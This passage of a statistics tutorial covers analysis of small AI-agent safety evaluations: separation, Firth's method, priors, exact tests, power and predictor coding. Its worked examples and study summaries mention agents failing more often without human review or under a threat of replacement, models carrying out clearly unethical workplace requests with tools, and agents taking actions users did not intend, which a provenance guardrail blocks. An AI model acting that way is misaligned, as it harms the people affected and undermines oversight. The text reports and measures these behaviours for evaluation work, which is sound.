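A 19th failure in the unreviewed condition widens the difference between the conditions but lowers the Wald z from 4.04 to 3.89. The log odds ratio rises by 19%, while its standard error rises by 23% because only one pass remains in the unreviewed condition. This is called the Hauck–Donner effect, named after the two statisticians who described it in 1977.

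*On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2020) reworks Hauck and Donner's original data, which had 100 observations in each group and 25 events in the first. The Wald z peaks at 8.1 when the second group has 91 events and falls to 5.5 by 99 events. Yee proves that in a two-by-two table the effect requires a log odds ratio of at least 2, which is an odds ratio of about 7.4. The effect therefore cannot occur in the original 8-against-3 result, which has a log odds ratio of 1.33. The likelihood-ratio test cannot show the effect, so it is the better test whenever the log odds ratio is larger than about 2 in either direction.

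### Firth's method

David Firth proposed his method in 1993 to correct a bias in maximum likelihood, which tends to exaggerate slopes in small samples. It adds a penalty to the log-likelihood ℓ:

ℓ*(b) = ℓ(b) + ½ log |I(b)|

Here |I(b)| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data would pin down the coefficients if b were their true values. With one yes/no predictor and 20 runs per condition, write w₀ = 20p₀(1 − p₀) and w₁ = 20p₁(1 − p₁). The matrix has w₀ + w₁ in its top left corner and w₁ in the other three places, so

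|I(b)| = (w₀ + w₁)w₁ − w₁² = w₀w₁

Half the logarithm of this product is ½ log p₀ + ½ log(1 − p₀) + ½ log p₁ + ½ log(1 − p₁), plus a constant. Adding it to the log-likelihood gives

ℓ* = 8.5 log p₁ + 12.5 log(1 − p₁) + 0.5 log p₀ + 20.5 log(1 − p₀) + constant

This is the ordinary log-likelihood with half a count added to each of the four cells. Touloumis (2026), in *Jeffreys-Type Penalized GEE for Correlated Binary Data with an Odds-Ratio Parameterization*, describes the penalty as a barrier because it falls without limit as a fitted probability approaches 0 or 1. The likelihood cannot rise without limit, so the penalized likelihood peaks at finite parameter values.

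The estimate follows from the new counts:

odds ratio = (8.5 × 20.5) / (12.5 × 0.5) = 27.9

SE = √(1/8.5 + 1/12.5 + 1/0.5 + 1/20.5) = 1.50

The approximate 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.5 to 526. Software that calculates the standard error with 20 runs per condition instead of 21 gives 1.4 to 566. For the original 8 failures against 3, the method lowers the odds ratio only from 3.78 to 3.40.

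A weakness of this method is that the estimate depends heavily on an imaginary half-failure. Adding 0.1 to each cell instead would have given an odds ratio of 135, and adding 1 would have given 14.5. Firth's choice of one half is well justified in theory as a correction for bias, but the 40 runs cannot confirm it.

The number of imaginary trials also grows with the number of coefficients in the model. Hashibe, Hongo and Shinozaki (2026), in *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization*, express the method as adding a fraction of a failure and an equal fraction of a pass to every trial. Across all trials, the added failures sum to half the number of coefficients, and so do the added passes. A model with 12 features and an intercept therefore adds 6.5 imaginary failures and 6.5 imaginary passes, while the data here contain only 8 real failures.

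These additions pull predicted rates towards 50%, which can distort a risk difference in either direction. In the 8-against-0 example, the predicted difference shrinks from 40 points to 38. Hashibe and colleagues found that the difference grew when they compared infection rates in smokers and non-smokers across records of 2,717 joint operations. Firth's method raised the standardised difference from 1.24 points to 1.65, partly because the half-counts moved the rate in one group of six smokers, who had a single infection, from 17% to 21%. Two published corrections make the average prediction match the observed rate again, but they gave different results, 1.49 and 0.98 points.

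### Why profile intervals suit Firth's method

A Wald interval is symmetric on the log-odds scale, but with no reviewed failures, the data provide strong evidence against small odds ratios and hardly any against very large ones. The penalised log-likelihood is 3.9 below its peak at the interval's lower end, 1.5, but only 1.0 below it at the upper end, 526.

A profile interval follows the actual shape of the curve by including every value where the curve is within 1.92 of its peak. It runs from 3.0 to about 3,700, and both limits are higher than the Wald limits. The Wald test gives a p-value of 0.026, while the penalised likelihood-ratio test gives 0.001.

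Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019), in *Bring More Data!*, tested Firth's method with profile intervals on 1,000 datasets in each of 72 simulated settings. Average coverage was 95.5% when the outcome occurred in a quarter of cases and 96% when it occurred in a tenth. In one of the hardest settings, with 80 observations, a 10% outcome rate and a true odds ratio of 16, the estimates were biased towards no effect, and the method detected an effect little more often than the 5% false-alarm rate. That setting has about eight events, the same number as the example, but its predictor was much less evenly balanced.

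Kosmidis and Firth point out that both kinds of interval always miss a true effect that is large enough, because the estimate can take only finitely many values and the upper limit therefore has a maximum. If the agent's true failure rate under review were zero, the true odds ratio would be infinite and every Firth interval would miss it.

### Weakly informative priors

A Bayesian analyst can keep the slope finite by stating in advance that enormous effects are unlikely. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) observe in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* that a slope above 5 is rare in practice, since it would raise a rate from 1% to about 50%. They recommend coding a yes/no predictor so that it averages zero, then giving each slope a Cauchy prior distribution centred on 0 with a scale of 2.5. The Cauchy is a bell-shaped curve with very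 heavy tails, placing 30% of its probability on slopes beyond 5 in either direction, compared with 5% for a normal distribution with the same scale.

That difference hardly matters when both conditions have plenty of failures and passes, but it matters a great deal when one has no failures. The table shows the 8-against-0 data refitted under both priors, with the weaker Cauchy prior that Gelman and colleagues use for the intercept.

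| Prior on the slope | Odds ratio at the posterior peak | Posterior median | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 30 | about 185 | 4.6 to more than 10 billion |
| Normal, scale 2.5 | 23 | 31 | 3.6 to about 790 |

The two priors nearly agree on the lower limit, which comes mainly from the data, but they disagree on the upper limit, which comes almost entirely from the prior. Software that reports only the posterior peak, as Gelman and colleagues' program approximately does, would hide most of this disagreement.

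Gelman and colleagues preferred the Cauchy prior because it predicted better than the normal on average across a collection of datasets and allows for an occasional very large effect. However, *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) proves that under separation the posterior mean may not exist, and that simulated slopes can be extremely large even when it does. On a real dataset with separation, the Cauchy prior predicted no better than the normal or a moderately heavy-tailed alternative. For a small safety evaluation with an empty cell, the normal prior seems the more sensible default, provided the analyst states it and shows the result under at least one other prior.

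### Exact conditional logistic regression

Exact logistic regression uses no penalty or prior. With one yes/no predictor, it gives the same interval as inverting Fisher's test. With the total fixed at eight failures, the probability that all eight fall in unreviewed runs is 0.16% if the odds ratio is 1, and doubling this gives Fisher's two-sided p-value of 0.003. The probability rises to 2.5% at an odds ratio of 2.3 and 50% at 16.4, and it approaches 100% as the odds ratio grows.

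The 95% interval is therefore 2.3 to infinity. Software commonly reports the 50% point, 16.4, as the estimate. With more predictors, the method compares the data only with rearrangements that also keep the same number of failures for each of the other features.

The infinite upper limit accurately reflects the data but isn't very useful. The method has a worse problem when there are several predictors, because few rearrangements may satisfy all the totals. With a continuous predictor such as prompt length, the observed arrangement may be the only one left, and the analysis then gives no information about the slope. The method is also stricter than the stated error rate implies, for the same reason that Fisher's test is.

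### A clear difference of unknown size

The methods agree that review and failure are related, but give very different answers about how strongly.

| Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, profile | infinite | 5.5 to infinity |
| Firth, Wald | 28 | 1.5 to 526 |
| Firth, profile | 28 | 3.0 to 3,700 |
| Cauchy prior (median) | 185 | 4.6 to more than 10 billion |
| Normal prior (median) | 31 | 3.6 to 790 |
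| Exact conditional | 16 | 2.3 to infinity |

All six intervals exclude 1, and Fisher's p-value is 0.003, but that p-value indicates only whether the difference could easily be due to chance. If one reviewed run had failed, Firth's odds ratio would have fallen from 28 to 8.8, while Fisher's p-value would have risen only to 0.02.

The difference in failure rates is much easier to interpret than the odds ratio. The agent failed 40 percentage points more often without review, and Newcombe's interval for that difference runs from 16 to 61 points. The interval is wide but finite, and calculating it requires no prior or penalty. The odds ratio is so uncertain because it depends on whether the failure rate with review is 1% or 0.001%. Twenty runs cannot distinguish between those rates, but the difference in failure rates is almost the same either way.

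Another response is to keep running reviewed trials until one fails. Šinkovec and colleagues compared this strategy with applying Firth's method to the original data. Removing the separation took up to 11.8 times as many observations on average. After accounting for the extra observations, Firth's method was more efficient in 68 of the 72 settings. More runs always add information, but the evaluator should not choose how many to run just to make the software converge.

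### Dropping the condition, and what Lumen-bench left out

The crudest remedy is to remove whatever causes the separation. In the 40-run example, removing the reviewed runs would leave nothing to compare. Removing the review predictor from a larger model would be nearly as bad because, as Gelman and colleagues note, discarding predictors until the model fits typically removes the strongest ones. In a safety evaluation, the groups with no failures are the safest ones observed, so leaving them out raises the overall failure rate.

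A large recent study shows when exclusion does less harm. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models clearly unethical workplace requests, such as filtering job candidates by sex, along with software tools that could carry them out. They ran 108 scenarios in five languages under two system prompts, one that told the model to refuse unethical requests and one that did not. They tested each combination without social pressure and with five kinds of it, for a total of 194,400 trials.

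Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful action in 6,480 trials each. Bonás and colleagues excluded these three from the logistic regression because it had a separate intercept for each model, so models with no harmful actions caused separation. Across the remaining 27 models, the odds ratio for the neutral prompt compared with the ethical one was 11.5, with an interval of 6.5 to 20.1.

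Excluding the three models with no failures doesn't change that odds ratio. When such a model has its own intercept, the best-fitting intercept is minus infinity whatever the effect of the prompt, so the model's trials contain no information about that effect. But the estimate now describes only models that misbehaved at least once. The exclusion does change absolute rates. Across all 30 models, harmful actions rose from 2.8% with the ethical prompt to 13.6% with the neutral one, a difference of 10.9 points. Without the three models, the difference would have been about 12.1 points.

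Bonás and colleagues handle this well by stating the exclusion and keeping all 30 models in the overall rates and the main language comparisons. They also checked whether models could complete legitimate tasks with the same tools, since a model that cannot use a tool will never misuse it. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its legitimate tasks, so its clean record was not simply due to a lack of ability. Dropping the model from every analysis would have lost one of the study's most useful results.

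### Firth's method in a study of gain-loss framing

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models and Human Decision Makers* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) kept the extreme cases and used Firth's method. The study tested whether a model's choice between a certain outcome and a gamble depends on wording, such as "200 people are saved" instead of "400 people will die". Six models made 11,519 choices after reading up to four cards with extra information. The outcome measured was whether the model chose the certain option. The paper calls this the safe choice, but the study did not test unsafe acts.

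Some models chose the certain option in every run with gain wording, which leaves an empty cell, just as 0 failures in 20 does. The table compares the gap in percentage points with the adjusted log odds ratio for some of the results. A negative log odds ratio means the model chose the certain option less often under loss wording.

| Model and card limit | Gap (points) | Log odds ratio | 95% Wald interval |
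|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, no cards | 88 | −5.6 | −6.4 to −4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no cards | 67 | −4.1 | −4.7 to −3.5 |
| GPT-4.1, no cards | 59 | −10.1 | −13.2 to −7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, four cards | 58 | −7.1 | −9.8 to −4.3 |
| GPT-4.1, four cards | 2 | −3.7 | −6.6 to −0.7 |

The results rank differently by gap than by log odds ratio. Llama 4 Maverick has the largest gap, but GPT-4.1 without cards has by far the largest log odds ratio. GPT-4o-mini's gap was smaller with four cards than with none, but its log odds ratio was larger. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap of 2 points corresponds to an odds ratio of about 40. Each gap compares two sets of 240 runs, so even samples this large don't prevent the problem when a model almost always does the same thing.

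Chandramouli and Gernand explain that the very large values occur where a model always chose the safe option under gain wording, and they rightly warn against comparing sizes. They advise comparing signs and intervals, but the intervals also need some caution because they are Wald intervals around Firth estimates. Profile intervals would have been a better choice. The study's main conclusions depend instead on the percentage-point gaps with Newcombe intervals, which remain easy to interpret when a model makes the same choice every time.

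## How many outcomes are needed to detect an effect or add a predictor

The original 40-run example, with 8 failures against 3, did not show a significant difference. The evaluator could have predicted before the first run that a nonsignificant result was more likely than not, even if dropping the review sentence really does raise the failure rate from 15% to 40%. A test's power is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size.

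### Calculating power

With true failure rates of 40% and 15% and 20 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is

s = √(0.40 × 0.60/20 + 0.15 × 0.85/20) = 0.136

The true gap D is 0.25, or 1.84 standard errors, and a significant result needs an observed gap of at least 1.96. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give the formula for this normal approximation, where Φ is the area under the normal curve to the left of a value:

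power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s) + Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

The last term is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, which is negligible here. The power is about 45%. Fisher's exact test is stricter, and adding up the probabilities of every split that would be significant under it gives a power of only 32%.

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which requires a true gap of 2.8 standard errors. Solving for the number of runs gives 47 per condition. Many calculators instead base the significance threshold on the average of the two rates, which gives 49, and the table uses this formula. At the $429 that a GPT-6 Astra run cost on AISI's simulated network, 49 runs in each of the two conditions would cost about $42,000.

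| True failure rates | Gap (points) | Runs per condition for 80% power | Expected failures in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 15% | 25 | 49 | 27 |
| 30% and 15% | 15 | 121 | 54 |
| 25% and 15% | 10 | 250 | 100 |
| 20% and 15% | 5 | 906 | 317 |
| 8% and 3% | 5 | 326 | 36 |
| 4% and 1.5% | 2.5 | 671 | 37 |
| 0.4% and 0.15% | 0.25 | about 6,900 | 38 |

Detecting a gap of 5 points instead of 10 takes nearly four times as many runs. With 20 runs per condition and a reviewed rate of 15%, the unreviewed rate would have to be about 57% for the evaluation to have 80% power.

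The first row and the last three all have a risk ratio of 2.67. The runs needed rise from 49 to about 6,900 as failures become rarer, but the expected number of failures rises only from 27 to 38. An evaluator can therefore use far fewer runs by choosing scenarios in which the agent fails more often, although the results are then less informative about ordinary use.

### Why significant estimates are usually too large

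Suppose the true failure rates are 25% and 15%. With 20 runs per condition, the standard error is 12.5 points, so the observed gap must exceed 24.6 points to be significant. Observed gaps come in steps of 5 points, so the smallest significant gap is 25 points, which is 2.5 times the true gap. The smallest significant gap on Fisher's test is also 25 points, at 5 failures against 0. Fisher's test also requires an observed odds ratio of at least 4.9 for significance, while the true odds ratio is 1.9.

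Gelman and Carlin call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. They estimate it by simulation, but Wong, in *Errors in Experiments*, gives a formula for results in the right direction. With δ for D/s and φ for the height of the normal curve,

exaggeration = 1 + φ(1.96 − δ) / {δ [1 − Φ(1.96 − δ)]}

For true rates of 25% and 15%, δ is 0.80 and the exaggeration ratio is 3.1. About one evaluation in eight would find a significant difference, and the average gap in those evaluations would be about 31 points, compared with a true gap of 10. For rates of 40% and 15% the ratio is 1.5, and at 80% power it is 1.12. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%.

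Gelman and Carlin give the example of a published survey in which women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a p-value of 0.035. Preferences change little during presidential campaigns, so they judged 2 points to be near the top of the plausible range. If the true difference were 2 points, the survey had 6% power. A statistically significant result would overstate the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average and would have a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction.

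These calculations are only as reliable as the assumed true difference, which has to come from outside the study. Using the observed rates of 40% and 15% to calculate the power of the finished 40-run evaluation only restates its p-value. A result exactly at the significance threshold always has an "observed power" of about 50%. Gelman and Carlin also warn against assuming the smallest difference that would matter in practice, because it may be larger than any plausible effect. That warning applies less when an evaluator wants to rule out a harmful increase. In that case, the evaluation should be large enough to detect the smallest increase that would change a deployment decision.

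Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that exaggeration ratios help with neither the design nor the interpretation of studies, and would rather teach critical effect sizes, the smallest observed effects that can be significant. Gelman replied that he still recommends the calculations and thinks researchers should do a design analysis for essentially every study, preferably by simulating data before they collect any. For a small evaluation, the critical effect size is easier to start with, because calculating the 25-point minimum doesn't require a guess about the true gap, whereas estimating how much a significant result is likely to exaggerate does.

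### Why odds ratios drift away from 1

Reporting every result, significant or not, removes this kind of exaggeration, but maximum-likelihood odds ratios are still biased away from 1 in small samples.

If the true reviewed failure rate is 15%, the expected count is 3 failures in 20. One failure fewer lowers the log-odds by 0.46, while one more raises them by only 0.35. These chance errors don't cancel, so the estimated log-odds are too low on average. In the unreviewed condition, where the rate is nearer 50%, the corresponding changes are 0.21 and 0.20 and almost cancel. The average error in one condition's log-odds is approximately

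(2p − 1) / [2np(1 − p)]

This is −0.14 for the reviewed runs and −0.02 for the unreviewed ones, so the log odds ratio is about 0.12 too high, which turns a true odds ratio of 3.78 into 4.25. Averaging odds ratios rather than their logarithms adds more upward bias. For example, estimates of half and double the true ratio average to 1.25 times the true ratio.

Nemes, Jonasson and colleagues (2009) measured the bias by simulation in *Bias in odds ratios by logistic regression modelling and sample size*. They created a population of 100,000 people with two risk factors, one continuous and one yes/no, and drew 1,000 samples at each size from 100 to 1,500. The bias shrank in proportion to 1/n. For the yes/no factor, whose true slope was −0.9, the bias was about −9.5/n. With 100 people, the average estimated slope is therefore about −1.0, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.37 instead of the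 true 0.41.

In *Adjustment for baseline characteristics in randomized trials using logistic regression*, simulated trials with two groups of 50 had a bias of 0.02 to 0.03 on a true log odds ratio of 1. Such a small bias hardly matters in a single evaluation, and even the bias of 0.12 in the 40-run example is less than a sixth of the standard error. Nemes and colleagues are more concerned about pooling, because averaging many small studies reduces random error but not the bias the studies share.

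The bias can be far worse when some combination of predictor and outcome is rare. *Sparse data bias* (Greenland, Mansournia and Altman, 2016) discusses a study of intensive care admission after joint replacement. Adjustment raised the odds ratio for smoking from 10.6 to 65, and the odds ratio for having a cemented joint from 1.02 to 56, with an interval of 1.6 to 1,894. A conditional odds ratio can legitimately be further from 1 than a pooled one (non-collapsibility), but this cannot turn almost no effect into one that large. Greenland and colleagues describe the hallmark of sparse-data bias as estimates that keep moving away from 1 when an analyst adds predictors.

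Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets*, simulated 100 people, about 5 of whom had an exposure and about 5 of whom had the outcome, with four predictors in the model. The average estimated odds ratio was 3.91 when the true value was 1 and 7.38 when it was 4. These averages need some care because they exclude datasets for which maximum likelihood gave no usable estimate. When the exposure has no effect, most datasets this sparse contain no exposed person with the outcome, and excluding them leaves mainly datasets in which the exposure happened to look harmful. An evaluation with half its runs in each condition is much less prone to this problem.

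### The rule of ten events per predictor

A popular rule is that a logistic regression needs at least ten events for each predictor, where an event is an occurrence of the rarer outcome. The 40-run example has 11 failures and 29 passes, so the rule allows one predictor. Studying all 12 features in the experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues would take 120 failures, or about 436 runs at the example's failure rate.

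Analysts often miscount predictors or events when they apply this rule. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* points out that the rule applies to the number of coefficients the model estimates, so a prompt with four wordings counts as three predictors. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* planned for ten patients per predictor instead of ten events. It had 115 patients but only 18 events for a model with six predictors, or three events per predictor, and it presents that model as exploratory.

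The evidence for requiring ten events per predictor is weak. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) compares three earlier simulation studies. Peduzzi and colleagues (1996) found no major problem above ten events per predictor. Vittinghoff and McCulloch (2007) concluded that this threshold was too strict, because severe problems mostly occurred between two and four events per predictor. Courvoisier and colleagues (2011) reported that substantial problems could remain above ten.

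To find out why these studies disagreed, van Smeden and colleagues simulated 465 scenarios with 10,000 datasets in each. The earlier studies had used different effect sizes, sample sizes and numbers of predictors, all of which affect the bias. They had also handled separation badly. Peduzzi's group and Vittinghoff and McCulloch discarded datasets when the software failed to converge, which can miss separated datasets because software often reports an estimate for them anyway. Courvoisier's group discarded any dataset with an odds ratio above 50 or below 1/50. In one scenario with four events and a true log odds ratio of 1.39, the apparent bias ranged from 0.19 to 41 depending only on how the researchers detected and removed separated datasets.

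In scenarios with two continuous predictors and hardly any separation, the average bias was 8.4% with 6 to 10 events per predictor, 4.8% with 12 to 18, and 2.9% with 20 to 30, with no sudden change at ten. Adding passes while holding the number of failures fixed also reduced the bias, which a rule based only on the number of failures can't account for. The joint-replacement study is a good counterexample to the rule because it had exactly ten events per predictor (120 events and 12 predictors).

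The rule is also a poor guide to power. Under it, the 8-against-0 result has too few failures for even one predictor, despite a Fisher p-value of 0.003. The 8-against-3 result has enough for one, but its design had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 25-point difference. Detecting a 2.67-fold difference with 80% power takes 27 to 38 failures for a single predictor.

### Planning for prediction or for one effect

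Some analysts want a model that predicts how likely the agent is to fail in each new situation. In *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models* (2018), van Smeden, Moons and colleagues simulated such models and judged them by their predictions for new cases. Their work led to a method that estimates the expected prediction error from the number of predictors, the total sample size and the share of cases with the event (here, a failure). The analyst chooses an acceptable error and calculates how many cases are needed to achieve it.

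Riley and colleagues proposed a different set of requirements in 2019. There should be enough data to estimate the overall failure rate precisely. The model's apparent fit, measured by Nagelkerke's R², should exceed its corrected fit by no more than 0.05. The shrinkage factor, by which the slopes are multiplied to keep predictions for new cases from being too extreme, should be at least 0.9.

The 40-run example falls well short of these requirements. A common estimate of the shrinkage factor is 1 − k/χ², where k is the number of predictors and χ² is the likelihood-ratio statistic. With one predictor and a statistic of 3.22, the factor is 0.69, which would reduce the odds ratio used for prediction from 3.78 to 2.5. A factor of 0.9 would require about 124 runs with the same failure rates. Estimating the overall failure rate of 27.5% to within 5 points would require about 307 runs.

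An evaluator who only wants to estimate the review sentence's effect doesn't need a good prediction model. The ordinary power calculation suits one main comparison with an analysis plan fixed in advance. Planning for precision is often better, because it doesn't depend on a significance threshold. If the failure rates are near 40% and 15%, an interval extending 10 points either side of the difference requires 142 runs per condition. An interval from half the odds ratio to double it requires about 96 per condition, because the standard error of the log odds ratio has to fall from 0.775 to 0.354.

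Greenland and colleagues cite a lower minimum of five events per predictor when a model is used only to adjust for confounding. They also recommend checking the actual counts. With random assignment, the evaluator can leave most other features out of the model without biasing the comparison.

### Choosing predictors by their p-values

Significance is a poor way to choose which predictors to keep, though analysts with too many often drop those that are not significant. It is reasonable to want fewer, because including too many can make sparse-data problems worse, as Greenland, Daniel and Pearce (2016) note in *Outcome modelling strategies in epidemiology*.

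Suppose an evaluator varies 12 features at random over 40 runs, with each feature present in half of them. If no feature affects the failure rate and each is tested independently at the 5% level, there is a 46% chance that at least one will be statistically significant. If two features each raise the failure rate from 15% to 25%, each has about a one-in-eight chance of being significant. The evaluator would then select, on average, 0.25 real features and 0.5 irrelevant ones. Two thirds of the features selected this way would be irrelevant, and the estimated effects of the real ones would be about three times too large.

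Greenland, Mansournia and Altman warn that if an analyst uses the same runs to select predictors and fit the final model, the model's intervals will be too narrow and its p-values too small unless the analysis accounts for the selection. Selection can also discard an important confounder because the sample was too small to show its effect. Stricter p-value cutoffs make these problems worse, so some statisticians advise a cutoff as lenient as 0.20. It is safer to choose one or two predictors before the first run, based on knowledge of how the agent works, and to label any other comparison as exploratory.

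### What shrinkage can and cannot repair

Shrinkage methods use a prior or a penalty, such as Firth's, to pull estimates towards no effect. In simulations by van Smeden and colleagues, Firth's method removed nearly all the small-sample bias and gave narrower intervals on average. Applying a mild penalty is also a useful check, because a large change in the estimate suggests that the data are sparse.

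Greenland and colleagues illustrate this with a study of 24 children that compared leukaemia cases with healthy controls. Three of the four children whose fathers were exposed to high radiation doses had leukaemia, compared with one of the other 20. The table shows the odds ratios for that study and the 40-run example, first without a penalty and then with increasingly strong penalties.

| Method | Leukaemia study | 40-run example |
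|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 57 | 3.78 |
| Firth's method | 30 | 3.40 |
| Prior with 95% of odds ratios between 1/39 and 39 | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| Prior with 95% of odds ratios between 1/4 and 4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

In the leukaemia study, moving one exposed case to the unexposed group would have cut the odds ratio from 57 to 19. With so little data, the estimate depends largely on the strength of the prior. The 40-run result is steadier, but a strong prior still halves its odds ratio.

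Shrinkage helps only to the extent that the prior is roughly right. In Gosho and colleagues' simulations of sparse data, the method that shrank estimates most gave an average odds ratio of 1.28 when the true value was 1, much closer than maximum likelihood's 3.91. When the true value was 4, the same method gave only 1.70. Firth's method did worse than maximum likelihood when the true value was 1, with an average of 4.90, partly because the simulations excluded datasets for many of which Firth's method can give an estimate.

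Shrinking a model's coefficients with a penalty does not add failures to the data. It cannot make up for the low power of a small evaluation, adjust for a confounder that the analyst left out, or show which of two features caused the failures when the two always occurred together.

### A null result from 34 cases

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, tested a guardrail that blocks an agent's action unless it can trace the action to the user's request. They compared it with asking a language model whether the action was acceptable. With 11 language models, they measured both failures to stop unwanted actions and interruptions of good ones.

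The new guardrail reduced missed errors from 44.3% to 2.1% on 148 records of agents doing something the user had not intended. She and colleagues measured unnecessary interruptions on only 34 records of agents behaving properly. The new guardrail interrupted 14.5% of these, compared with 10.9% for the simpler method. The rate rose by an average of 8 points in 8 of the 11 models, but none of the increases was significant after correction for multiple tests. The paper's abstract reports no statistically significant increase in unnecessary interruptions.

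The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 7 points for a typical model. With 11 tests, the Holm correction counts no increase as significant unless the smallest p-value is below 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. For a typical model, this requires an observed increase of about 18 points. If the guardrail really added 8 points of unnecessary interruptions for one model, the study had only about a 7% chance of detecting it at that threshold.

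For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 4.1% to 17.6%, and an approximate 95% interval for the increase runs from −2 to +29 points. A developer could not reasonably take that as evidence of no difference. The paper's limitations section warns that the small sample limits power and that readers should not over-interpret the result. It is still plausible that the guardrail catches far more errors than it adds interruptions, as the paper concludes, because the 42-point improvement is much larger than the likely increase in interruptions.

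To support a claim of no meaningful increase, evaluators must choose the largest acceptable increase (the margin) in advance and obtain an interval that lies below it. If the margin is 5 points and the guardrail in fact adds none, She and colleagues would need about 410 properly behaved records for one model with the same variability. That would give them an 80% chance of showing, with a one-sided 95% limit, that the increase is below the margin.

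## How the coding of predictors changes the result

Before fitting a logistic regression, the analyst must assign each condition a number. In the 40-run example, x is 1 for an unreviewed run and 0 for a reviewed one. Other codings are equally valid, and the software prints a different odds ratio for each.

| Coding | Intercept | Slope | Odds ratio | 95% Wald interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed 1, reviewed 0 | −1.73 | 1.33 | 3.78 | 0.83 to 17.3 |
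| Reviewed 1, unreviewed 0 | −0.41 | −1.33 | 0.26 | 0.058 to 1.21 |
| Unreviewed +1, reviewed −1 | −1.07 | 0.66 | 1.94 | 0.91 to 4.2 |

All three rows describe the same fit, with failure rates of 15% and 40% and a Wald p-value of 0.09. The second row uses the unreviewed runs as the reference category, so its odds ratio is 1/3.78. In the third row the two conditions are two units apart, so the odds ratio per unit is the square root of 3.78, or 1.94. Reading 1.94 as the full effect of dropping the review sentence would badly understate that effect.

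Firth's method also gives the same fit under all three codings, but an ordinary prior on the slope does not. A normal prior with a scale of 2.5 applies to the whole log odds ratio under the first coding and to half of it under the third, so the same prior allows log odds ratios twice as large under the third. An analyst who uses such a prior therefore has to report the coding too.

### Choosing a reference category

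Suppose the evaluator also recorded how long each task would take a person, with ten runs at each of four lengths. The 11 failures are now spread over four groups.

| Task length | Failures | Passes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 20 minutes | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| 40 minutes | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| 80 minutes | 5 | 5 | 50% |

If the analyst treats the lengths as four unrelated categories, the model estimates three odds ratios, each comparing one category with the reference category. Many programs use the first category as the reference by default.

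| Task length | Odds ratio against 10 minutes | Odds ratio against 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | reference | 0.11 (0.01 to 1.24) |
| 20 minutes | 2.25 (0.17 to 30) | 0.25 (0.03 to 1.8) |
| 40 minutes | 3.86 (0.33 to 46) | 0.43 (0.07 to 2.7) |
| 80 minutes | 9.0 (0.81 to 100) | reference |

The 10-minute group has only one failure, so using it as the reference adds 1/1 + 1/9, or 1.11, to the variance of every log odds ratio. Using the 80-minute group adds only 0.40. For the 20-minute tasks, the upper confidence limit is 175 times the lower one when the 10-minute group is the reference and 53 times when the 80-minute group is. If the 10-minute group had no failures, separation would make every odds ratio that uses it as the reference infinite.

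The likelihood-ratio test of whether length matters gives a statistic of 4.46 on three degrees of freedom (p = 0.22), whichever level is the reference. An analyst should report that overall test and choose a reference with plenty of failures and passes, unless one level is the natural baseline. In Gringras's study, direct prompting was the obvious baseline for three scaffolds and also had plenty of data, with about 15,000 responses.

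### What a main effect means when the model has an interaction

An interaction lets the effect of one predictor depend on the value of another. Suppose half the runs in each review condition also contained a threat to replace the agent.

| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1 of 10 fail | 2 of 10 fail |
| Unreviewed | 2 of 10 fail | 6 of 10 fail |

Without a threat, dropping review multiplies the odds of failure by 2.25. With one, it multiplies them by 6. The model with an interaction is

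log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂w + b₃xw

where w is 1 for a run with a threat. The slope b₁ is the effect of x when w is 0, because the other terms with w in them vanish. Software often labels it the main effect of review, but here it describes only the runs without a threat. If the analyst makes the threat the reference category, the same line of output changes.

| Coding of the threat | "Main effect" of dropping review | p-value |
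|---|---|---|
| No threat 0, threat 1 | 2.25 | 0.54 |
| Threat 0, no threat 1 | 6.0 | 0.08 |
| No threat −1, threat +1 | 3.67 | 0.12 |

The third coding gives the geometric mean of 2.25 and 6. All three fits reproduce the four observed rates exactly, so none of these p-values is more correct than the others. Each tests a different hypothesis, and anyone reporting one has to state which hypothesis it tests.

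The same problem would arise with Gringras's sycophancy results, where map-reduce, the task-splitting scaffold, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate of safe answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. With a safe answer coded 1, a logistic regression with an interaction between model and scaffold would give a map-reduce "main effect" odds ratio of 0.49 with Opus as the reference model and 3.4 with Llama. Leaving out the interaction wouldn't help much, since the pooled change was only +0.4 percentage points, which hides the opposite changes in these two models.

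Small evaluations can rarely estimate interactions. In the example, the ratio of the two odds ratios is 6/2.25, or 2.67, with an interval from 0.10 to 70. Its standard error is 1.67, compared with 0.775 for the simple effect of review. Estimating the interaction as precisely as that simple effect would take more than four times as many runs.

### Units, logarithms and ordered levels

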